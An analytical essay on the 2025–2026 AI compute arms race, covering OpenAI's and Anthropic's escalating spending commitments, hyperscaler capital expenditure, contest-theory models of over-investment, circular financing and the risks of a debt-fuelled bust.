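OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest example of two labs responding to each other, and Anthropic was the more cautious at first. Around December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary that draws on reporting by The Information. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, as quoted in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In February Amodei said that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players".

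In April OpenAI presented Anthropic's caution to investors as a weakness. In a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reviewed, OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, against an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic. It said it planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have only seven or eight by the end of 2027.

Later that month Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) presented the deal as a sign that Anthropic would spend heavily on compute, the advantage OpenAI had been advertising. In *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Ojha similarly writes that "Anthropic went shopping" after OpenAI had spent weeks attacking its shortage of compute.

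But Anthropic had started buying computing capacity well before the memo. In November 2025 it committed to spend at least $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud and announced $50 billion of data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack. By April it was running short of capacity and had changed its pricing so that its heaviest business users paid more. The memo and the Amazon deal may both have been responses to that shortage. At most, OpenAI's attack probably made Anthropic more eager to close and publicise deals it already needed.

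More deals followed with SpaceX in May and with the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale in August. The table shows how the totals changed. OpenAI's figures are spending forecasts, and Anthropic's are mostly contracts.

| Date | OpenAI, through 2030 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | | $180 billion planned through 2029 |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | |
| September 2026 | $750 billion | Up to $517 billion of deals since October 2025 |
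| Late October 2026 | $856 billion | Up to $807 billion, including estimated further spending |
| November 2, 2026 | | $895.4 billion |
| November 10, 2026 | | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic's total passed OpenAI's in November, but the two cover different periods. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total before the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI's forecast through 2030 is almost twice that $451.6 billion. That gap may shrink, because Anthropic can still sign more contracts for those years and OpenAI can still cut its plan.

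Actual spending is easier to compare. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). If both growth rates continued, Anthropic's spending would catch up with OpenAI's in late 2027.

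Anthropic seems to have spent much more than it had expected in the spring. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites an April Wall Street Journal figure of nearly $65 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined 2026 spending on training and running models. If OpenAI accounted for $50 billion of that, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion for the year. By the end of September it had spent about $19 billion.

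The most obvious explanation is demand from Anthropic's customers. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, and its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much, according to figures in the amended prospectus that Rijo reports. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the start of 2026 and September, by 정's figures, and its spending forecast rose by 29% over roughly the same period. So the lab with the faster-growing revenue increased its commitments more. Larger commitments may also have contributed to revenue growth, because a lab with more compute can serve more customers.

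In November Anthropic also sold shares to the public. In its November 17 filing, it planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* a final offering of 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion. The sale didn't commit Anthropic to buying more compute, but it made the company more likely to honour its existing contracts.

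Any change rivals made to their spending because of the sale would probably not show in public figures before 2027. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had reported their third-quarter results before trading began on November 19, and they normally give their next guidance in late January or early February. OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly guidance.

### The reasons executives gave

Executives mostly said they were spending to serve customers. When Amazon announced its $200 billion plan in February, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited "strong demand for our existing offerings" along with opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. In October he said of Amazon's new AI capacity that "customers are gobbling it up". Anthropic (2026) said in May that it would use part of a $65 billion funding round to "expand compute to meet growing demand".

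Others said they feared investing too little, a reason for spending that does not depend on having unserved customers. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was far greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would run a greater risk by moving too slowly.

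In December 2025, EconoTimes reports, Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while too many commitments could leave Anthropic without enough revenue to cover them. Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected demand to exceed about nine times in ten.

A simple example shows what such a rule implies. Suppose Anthropic loses 1 in profit for each unit of compute it lacks, and 9 for each unit it buys but can't use. If it orders at the 10th percentile of forecast demand, the next unit has a 10% chance of sitting idle, for an expected loss of 0.9, and a 90% chance of being sold, for an expected gain of 0.9. Because these are equal, the order is right for a company that considers excess nine times as costly as shortage.

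Now suppose a rival builds spare capacity, so that customers who can't get enough from Anthropic leave for good. Each missing unit then costs Anthropic 3 instead of 1, and the best order moves up to the 25th percentile. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, Anthropic's order rises from 10 units to 25. But the order would also rise to 25 if no rival had built anything and Anthropic's demand forecast had widened to between 0 and 250 units.

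The executives' explanations are therefore weak evidence about cause. A company may be right that it is responding to demand, even if it would have ordered less had its rivals lacked the capacity to serve its customers. Executives also choose which reasons to give based on their audience. Jassy had to justify a $220 billion budget to shareholders, who would probably rather hear about waiting customers than about keeping up with Microsoft.

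### Companies that held back

Apple is the clearest exception. It spent about $13 billion on capital expenditure in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025. Apple could have borrowed on terms as good as almost any other company's, so cheap finance alone can't have caused the boom. Its restraint is weaker evidence about the role of rivalry, because Apple neither runs a large public cloud nor sells access to a frontier model, and so had less to lose if Google or OpenAI pulled ahead.

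Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast twice in 2026, largely because of lease accounting and late deliveries. In July it lowered the forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion because more of its future data-centre leases would be operating leases (陆, *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft counts finance leases as capital expenditure but not operating leases, so the change lowered the forecast without necessarily reducing the number of data centres. In October it lowered the forecast to $170 billion because suppliers would deliver some GPU capacity later than planned (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). It expected spending to speed up again once the capacity arrived.

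Reports disagree about which year these forecasts cover. 陆 gives 2026, while 金融界's *微软破局"AI烧钱恐慌"！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) gives Microsoft's 2027 fiscal year, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027. The October cut fits calendar 2026 better. Microsoft expected the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, so the delay would move spending out of calendar 2026 but keep it within the fiscal year.

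Amazon kept its 2026 spending guidance at $220 billion in October, but only two months of the year were left, so this was little sign of restraint. It had just spent $77 billion in a single quarter, well above what analysts expected, and said it would spend meaningfully more in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia*. If Amazon was responding to its rivals, its 2027 plans are where that would show.

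Investors seem to have encouraged restraint more than matching rivals' spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $640 billion in market value after the February announcements, according to Bloomberg figures that heise cites. Microsoft's shares rose almost 9% in after-hours trading when it cut its spending forecast in July. Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of value in October, which Parekh attributes to its spending. Spending explains only part of these price changes, because the companies also released other news at the same times, such as strong cloud growth at Microsoft in July and disappointing growth at Alphabet in October.

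These companies kept raising their budgets even though their share prices often fell when they did. This counts against the idea that investors forced them to keep up with one another. OpenAI may have seen its own investors differently, since it sent them a memo presenting its larger compute plans as its main advantage.

### Telling a reply from a shared cause

Labs that respond to one another can leave the same spending record as labs that don't. Suppose two labs each spend bR + cD, where R is the rival's spending, D is demand, and b and c measure how strongly a lab responds to each. If b is 0 and c is 2, one extra unit of demand raises each lab's spending by 2. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, the extra unit raises each lab's spending by 1 directly, and the labs' responses to each other add another 1, for the same total of 2. Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles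 Manski.

Demand rose enough to account for a large part of the increase in spending. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, also appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The same issue found that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Such steady growth suggests that no single announcement changed total spending much, though a steady arms race could produce the same pattern.

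Finance was another shared cause. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Anthropic therefore can't have based the plan on existing customers alone, though it could have based it on expected demand. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing in the same way for several labs, including OpenAI. If they succeed, competing labs may expand at the same time because the same lenders made money available to all of them.

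Supply can also make rivals' spending rise and fall together. When every buyer is waiting for chips, they all spend more when factories deliver more. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

The timing of decisions could help separate these explanations. A company responding to a rival needs time after the rival's move to plan and negotiate an order, whereas a shared cause can lead several companies to act at once. Announcement dates are a poor guide because public companies report within weeks of one another and labs plan their orders long in advance. The dates when companies opened negotiations or reserved power would be more useful, but most are private.

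Researchers could also compare the size of the responses. If labs are responding to rivals, a company should respond most to its closest competitors, and more to surprise announcements than to expected ones. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for business customers, so an unexpectedly large order by one should affect the other more than Meta. If memory prices drive the increases, the companies that buy the most memory should raise their budgets the most, whoever their rivals are.

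Meta is a better test than Apple of whether cloud demand explains the spending. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so customers waiting for cloud capacity can't explain its spending as easily as they explain Amazon's. Yet it raised its 2026 spending guidance by almost as large a percentage as Amazon did. The increase fits Zuckerberg's stated fear of being too slow, but Meta may also expect better models to improve its advertising and other products. The comparison therefore weakens the explanation based on cloud demand but doesn't prove that Meta was responding to rivals.

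*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the technology sector's very large capital spending was confined to fewer than half a dozen of them, over two years. It found no significant correlation between a company's use of AI and its capital expenditure. The study reports associations without making causal claims, and it does not test whether one company's spending changed another's.

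The most convincing test would use an event that changed one company's spending without changing demand. In the example with two labs, suppose a supplier's failure directly cuts lab A's spending by 1. If b is 0, lab B does not change its spending. If b is 0.5, B cuts back too, A responds to B's cut, and A ends up spending 1.33 less and B 0.67 less. Dividing B's change by A's gives b.

Microsoft's late GPU deliveries in October 2026 were an event of this kind. But the change was only $5 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion that year, according to Herrera (2026), *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Any response by rivals would be too small to detect. Anthropic's contracts could provide larger tests, because nearly a quarter of its commitments by value are conditional or open to termination. If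 a local authority refused a permit for a large site, researchers could check whether OpenAI or Google then changed its own orders. They would also have to account for rivals buying the chips and power Anthropic no longer needed, which they might do just because these had become available.

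## Why the combined spending can exceed what the prize justifies

Whether the labs expanded because of one another or because of demand, they may have spent too much in total. Even if each lab responds to its rivals in the way that is best for itself, all of them can end up worse off than if they had agreed to spend less. This happens because revenue a lab takes from a rival is a gain for that lab but not for the industry.

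### How competition uses up the prize

Economists call this loss rent dissipation. The rent is the profit from winning, and the competitors use it up in trying to win. In the simple contest, where a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, the best-reply formula shows how much they lose. If N equal labs compete for a prize V, each faces rivals who together spend N − 1 times as much as it does. Each lab then spends V(N − 1)/N², and the total is V(N − 1)/N. For a prize of 100:

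| Number of labs | Spending per lab | Total spending | Expected profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 12.2 | 85.7 | 2.0 |

A lab with no rivals could win a prize worth 100 for almost nothing. As more labs enter, each spends less, but their combined spending approaches the full value of the prize.

In an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender always wins and everyone pays, total spending on average equals the value of the prize. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If one planned to spend 40, the other would spend 41, and the first would then prefer 42. This continues up to 100, where giving up becomes better, so neither lab can settle on a predictable amount. In equilibrium, each picks at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Spending 30 then wins the prize 30% of the time and earns 30 on average,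 so a lab expects to break even whatever it spends. Each lab spends 50 on average, and their combined spending exceeds 100 half the time. With more labs, the average total is still 100.

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) used an all-pay contest to derive policies for a race to build AI with general abilities. An all-pay auction probably overstates the waste among today's labs, because the second- and third-best models still earn billions. But labs can spend as much as the whole prize even when the highest spender isn't certain to win. If a lab's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to the power of 1.5, doubling its spending multiplies its weight in the contest by 2.8 instead of 2. Three equal labs would then each spend a third of the prize, for a combined total equal to the whole prize.

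The labs waste less when they value winning unequally. If one values it at 150 and the other at 100, the weaker lab stays out of the auction a third of the time, and average total spending falls to 83.3.

In all these examples the labs know what the prize is worth, so none of them expects to lose money, since any lab that did could spend nothing instead. Their combined spending can exceed the prize on average only if they overestimate the prize. Three labs in the simple contest together spend two-thirds of what they believe the prize is worth. If they believe it is worth 180 and it turns out to be worth 100, they will have spent 120.

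### When spending enlarges the prize

The examples also assume that spending affects only who wins, but data centres let the industry serve more customers and build better models. Suppose three labs' combined revenue is 20 times the square root of their combined spending, so that quadrupling the spending doubles the revenue. Acting together, they would maximise their profit by spending 100, collecting 200 and keeping 100. If each lab instead sets its own spending and gets a share of revenue equal to its share of spending, they spend 278 in total, collect 333 and keep 56. Their spending is 2.8 times the amount that maximises their joint profit, even though every dollar adds to revenue.

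But the level of spending that is best for the labs may not be best for society, because customers often gain more from a service than they pay for it, and other companies learn from published research. If the total benefit to society were one and two-thirds times the labs' revenue, 278 would be the right amount to spend. If it were twice their revenue, the right amount would be 400, and the race would produce too little investment. Whether the labs are overspending from society's point of view therefore depends on how much of AI's value they capture.

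### The BIS estimate

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, estimated the excess for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper models the boom as a contest over time in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and the winners take most of the revenue. Part of each firm's gain comes at the others' expense, so firms commit more capital than the returns to society justify.

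Firms in the model also invest early to get a head start, which can leave them spending more than the prize is worth. Suppose three labs will learn next year whether the prize is 150 or 50, and both are equally likely. If they all wait, they will spend a total of 100 on a prize of 150 or 33 on a prize of 50. If they all commit now, they will spend 66.7, based on the average prize of 100. Average spending is the same, but if the prize turns out to be 50, they will have spent 66.7 on it. Each lab may still commit now, because if it waits and the others don't, they get the head start.

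Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to match company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a baseline that *The AI investment race* (2026) calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, because customers then buy little more when prices fall, and a new data centre mostly takes business from existing ones. In the example with three labs, if revenue grew with the fourth root of spending instead of the square root, the labs would spend 4.3 times the amount that would be best for them jointly, instead of 2.8 times.

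Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Applying the two BIS ratios to that single year gives only a rough estimate of the efficient amount. At a ratio of 1.5, it would be about $490 billion, which is more than the four companies spent in 2025, so much of the growth since 2024 would be justified. At a ratio of three, it would be about $240 billion, roughly what they spent in 2024, so almost none of that growth would be justified.

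Both ratios are estimates from a model, because nobody can observe the efficient amount of investment. A model in which firms compete for a few dominant positions is likely to produce an estimate of some over-investment whatever data are used, and the data mostly affect how much.

The model also covers how a boom ends. Firms borrow to invest, and AI hardware is specialised, so a firm forced to sell its chips in a bust must sell to other AI firms, which are probably short of money too. Suppose chips that normally resell for 60 fetch only 30. The sale would still cover debts of 20, but not 50. In the model, these losses grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts.

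Finally, Rungcharoenkitkul analysed the network of financial links between firms and found that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially if the network is concentrated. Suppose a lab fails owing 30 to a cloud company that can absorb a loss of only 20. The cloud company then fails, and its suppliers lose the remaining 10. If the lab had owed 10 to each of three such companies, all three would have survived.

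*Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS annual report, uses the same model to compare two outcomes for investment between 2025 and 2030. In one, AI earns the full revenue the model predicts. In the other, its productivity is half as high and investors withdraw some of their financing. The industry's surplus, meaning revenue minus investment and debt payments, shrinks as firms commit more, and can become negative if AI disappoints.

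### Circular financing

Circular financing creates some of the links in that network. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in a lab, and the lab commits to buying chips or computing power over several years. The investor may also back a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

Suppose a cloud company pays 10 for shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy 30 worth of computing from it over five years. The cloud company builds a data centre for 18 to fill the order. The lab's first payments return the 10, which the cloud company records as revenue, and the lab has to raise the other 20 from customers or new investors. If it succeeds, the cloud company earns 12 on the contract and still owns the shares. If the lab runs out of money after paying the first 10, the cloud company has only recovered its own 10 and is left with worthless shares and a data centre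 without a tenant.

Such a deal resembles a sale in which the supplier takes part of the payment in shares. It can make sense for both sides, because the lab gets computing it could not otherwise afford and the supplier shares in the lab's success. But the supplier could lose as an investor and as a seller at once. Outsiders may also mistake the order for independent evidence of demand, although the supplier provided a third of the money.

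These deals have made several rivals investors in one another. When Anthropic made its November 2025 commitment to Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Google and Amazon, Anthropic's other large cloud suppliers, have also invested in it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027, based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of its Trainium chips. Amazon's building plans therefore depend on two labs that compete for customers.

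The neocloud CoreWeave has even more overlapping relationships. According to The Atlantic's *Something Ominous Is Happening in the AI Economy*, Nvidia was CoreWeave's only chip supplier, one of its main investors and one of its customers, while OpenAI was a customer and a major investor. Microsoft provided as much as 70% of CoreWeave's revenue.

CoreWeave's customers now help finance it. In the third quarter of 2026, they paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow, while its interest bill was $846 million (Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026)). A customer that has paid in advance has a reason to help CoreWeave survive, even if CoreWeave also serves the customer's competitors.

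### Whether shared ownership softens competition

Owning part of a rival gives a company less reason to compete with it. In the contest with two equal labs and a prize of 100, suppose lab A has a 20% stake in lab B. If A takes a dollar of expected winnings from B, A loses 20 cents through its shares. A cuts its spending from 25 to 19.8, B's barely changes at 24.7, and the total falls from 50 to 44.4. Selling to a rival can have a similar effect, because a supplier that drives its customer out of business loses that customer's orders.

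But the same money can keep a rival in the race. Suppose B can raise only 4. A's best reply is 16, so total spending is 20. If a cloud company gives B enough money to spend as much as it likes, both labs spend 25 and the total rises to 50. The cloud company then sells more computing, and it may care little which lab wins.

Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini but also earns revenue by supplying it. Google could weaken Anthropic by refusing it money or chips, but Amazon and Microsoft could replace much of what Google withheld. Google would then lose the revenue and still face the competitor. Each supplier may therefore want to finance Anthropic, even if all of them would face less competition if none of them did.

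Circular financing probably intensifies competition when a lab has no other source of money and weakens it once the lab can raise money elsewhere. Anthropic depended less on its suppliers' investments after its share sale in November 2026 than it had in 2025. The suppliers still hold their stakes, so the weakening effect should now matter more. But no study has measured either effect among the frontier labs, and BIS notes that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly.

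### Cash flow, debt and the risk of a bust

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres with the money their businesses brought in. In the first nine months of 2026, the capital expenditure of five of them exceeded their operating cash flow. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* that the gap was widening quickly.

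The change came roughly when past growth rates implied it would. Epoch AI fitted trends to the results of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from early 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projected that Meta would reach that point around the third quarter of 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the company's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) had already turned negative by October 2026.

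The shortfall is still small for companies of this size. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, and their combined free cash flow was about −$25 billion (中财网 (2026), in *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支*). Microsoft still covered its spending with cash from its operations. The trend matters more than the amount, because the four companies' operating cash flow rose only 10.4% from a year earlier while their cash capital expenditure more than doubled.

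Borrowing has filled much of the gap. New debt at the five companies rose from 9% of capital expenditure in their 2024 fiscal years to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June 2026. Some of the borrowing does not appear on the companies' balance sheets. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company owns the data centre, raises equity from several sponsors and borrows the rest from private investors. The technology company then leases the building, often with a right to leave early. That right protects the tenant in a bust but leaves the lenders with a specialised building they may struggle to rent to anyone else.

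Lenders do not seem to demand extra interest for this risk. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, studied private credit, mainly loans made by investment funds instead of banks. Outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. These loans carried an average interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other borrowers, so lenders apparently considered them about as risky as other loans. Share prices, meanwhile, implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. Both groups could also be right. A lender gains nothing if AI profits triple, so a large chance of such success would raise share prices without changing loan terms much. This would require failures to remain uncommon.

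In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues also judged the boom modest by historical standards. They put AI-related investment at about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Wachter and Wachter, however, put the five companies' 2026 spending at 2.4% of GDP, well above the 1.5% peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. Their figure includes spending outside the United States and outside AI, so the true share is lower, but the boom no longer looks modest.

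### The case that the spending is justified

The companies are selling most of what they build. Combined revenue at the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds rose 55.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 中财网, and CoreWeave's backlog of signed orders reached $132.5 billion. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August. The railways and the early internet also attracted more capital than they could repay, but their investors often built well ahead of demand.

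Data centres can be full even when spending is excessive. In the contest model, the labs use everything they buy, and the excess comes from using it to take customers from one another. Some of the buyers are also labs that pay partly with their suppliers' money. Chip sales are even weaker evidence. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite Nvidia's $75.2 billion of quarterly data-centre revenue as a sign of real demand, but most of that revenue comes from the same spending that the demand is supposed to justify. The test is whether the people and businesses that use AI will pay enough to cover its cost. If the equipment and buildings last five years on average, $730 billion of spending in 2026 adds about $146 billion a year in costs before electricity. Revenue could reach that level soon if it keeps growing as it has, but the companies plan to spend even more in 2027.

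Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They consider the largest public infrastructure companies well supported by actual revenue. Their worries include highly valued private labs, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits.

Wachter and Wachter work backward from the spending. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, and calculate how good AI would have to be to justify that investment. The investment they expect for 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. This is a useful measure of what the companies must believe, but it can't show that the total spending is efficient. In the contest with three labs, each lab's last dollar also breaks even, but its entire return is taken from the other labs. If this kind of rivalry drives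 part of the spending, the companies may expect a smaller improvement than 2.7-fold.

A company with large profits elsewhere may also be right to build more than it expects to need. If demand grows 70% a year, a company with 50% too much capacity will fill it in about nine months. The wait would cost Alphabet or Microsoft some profit, and their chips would lose value, but it wouldn't threaten their survival. A neocloud with interest to pay could fail in that time, and a company that still had cash could then buy its chips for much less than they cost to build. The prospect of a bust therefore gives the richest companies less reason to hold back than it gives rivals who borrow to keep up.

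## Why the largest spender may not win

A company rich enough to survive a bust may still not have the best models or the most revenue, because its spending advantage can shrink at each of several stages. It first has to turn its money into working chips and set enough of them aside for research. It then has to make discoveries, stay ahead of rivals who copy them, and persuade customers to pay for the result.

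Suppose lab A announces four times as much computing capacity as lab B. A quarter of A's capacity arrives late, and all of B's arrives on time. A has more customers, so it uses half of its capacity for research, while B uses two-thirds. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and each lab quickly learns 40% of what the other discovers.

| Stage | Lab A | Lab B | A's advantage |
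|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity announced | 400 | 100 | 4 times |
| Capacity running on time | 300 | 100 | 3 times |
| Capacity used for research | 150 | 66.7 | 2.25 times |
| Research speed | 12.2 | 8.2 | 1.5 times |
| Speed including copied discoveries | 15.5 | 13.1 | 1.2 times |

These numbers are invented, and a large lab may do better than A at some stages. For example, suppliers can give priority to big orders. But the arithmetic shows how a company could spend four times as much as a rival and gain little from the extra spending.

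### From money to working chips

Only part of OpenAI's $856 billion plan is under contract, and the company can't train models with money it hasn't raised. Even a lab with the money has to wait for hardware and power. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the processors themselves did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. New memory factories will add little supply before 2027 or 2028.

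Delays matter a lot because the labs are growing so fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, a lab that expands six months late has half the computing power it planned.

When a company buys its chips also affects how much it gets for its money. Matsuoka estimates that a company buying its first AI chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth as an established company running older chips it has already paid off. For purchases in 2027, the ratio falls to about 1.9. The established company therefore has more room to cut prices now, and it may not be the company spending the most this year. The comparison leaves out what the established company originally paid for its chips, so it doesn't show which company invested more wisely.

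SpaceX does not use all the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists its Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. But SpaceX had leased all of its older Colossus 1, with more than 200,000 chips, to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI division probably used the least compute of the five American labs Epoch AI compared.

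On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk said that SpaceX's then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 could overtake Claude within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). An executive who ranks a competitor's product above his own is fairly credible, though Anthropic is also one of SpaceX's largest customers. The remark is good evidence that owning the largest data centre did not give SpaceX the best model, but much weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because Anthropic was using some of SpaceX's chips.

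### From chips to discoveries

A lab's customers compete with its researchers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used compute equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers that year, which leaves the equivalent of about 870,000 chips for research. Anthropic devoted less than a third of its compute spending to serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it had used two-thirds of its 2025 compute for research, that would have been equivalent to about 790,000 chips. OpenAI used 46% more compute than Anthropic in total, but on that assumption it used only about 10% more for research.

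That calculation combines figures from two periods and relies on rough estimates, so the true difference could be much larger or could favour Anthropic. The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A lab with a billion users has to use many of its chips to serve them, while a lab with fewer users can devote more to its next model.

Extra research compute also tends to bring diminishing returns. Suppose research speed equals the square root of the product of researchers and compute. If a lab has four times as many researchers and four times as much compute as a rival, it works four times as fast. If it has four times the compute but the same number of researchers, it works only twice as fast, because each researcher has to design and interpret four times as many experiments.

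The smaller lab can close this gap with better methods. If it needs only a quarter as much compute for the same experiment, its 100 units are equivalent to the larger lab's 400, and both labs progress at a speed of 20. If its methods are only twice as efficient, its speed is 14.1. The advantage lasts only until the larger lab adopts the same methods. In the fourfold case, the larger lab's speed then rises to 40, again twice the smaller lab's 20.

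No one has measured whether the square root is the right rule for AI research, but overall progress does fit some kind of diminishing return. Epoch AI found that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI needed several times more compute each year over much of that period. But a point has no fixed economic value, and a few points near the top may be worth far more to customers than the same number lower down.

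Individual models vary much more than any simple rule would predict. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train four models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (septillion calculations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
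| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the training compute. About half a year after Grok 4, the Chinese lab Moonshot matched its score with less than an eightieth of the compute. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on all four scores overlap. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were three times the true amount, xAI would have used far more compute than OpenAI for a similar result. The figures also leave out the experiments done before the final training run, and these experiments take up most of a typical lab's research compute.

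### How rivals catch up

Moonshot could learn from half a year of other labs' work that was not available to xAI in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of their models.

A shortage of compute may push a lab to invent efficient methods. A lab with less compute can also take risks that would be too expensive in a much larger training run. But Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs innovate faster overall. Testing an idea takes compute, and some innovations save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. The richest labs can also hire away the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

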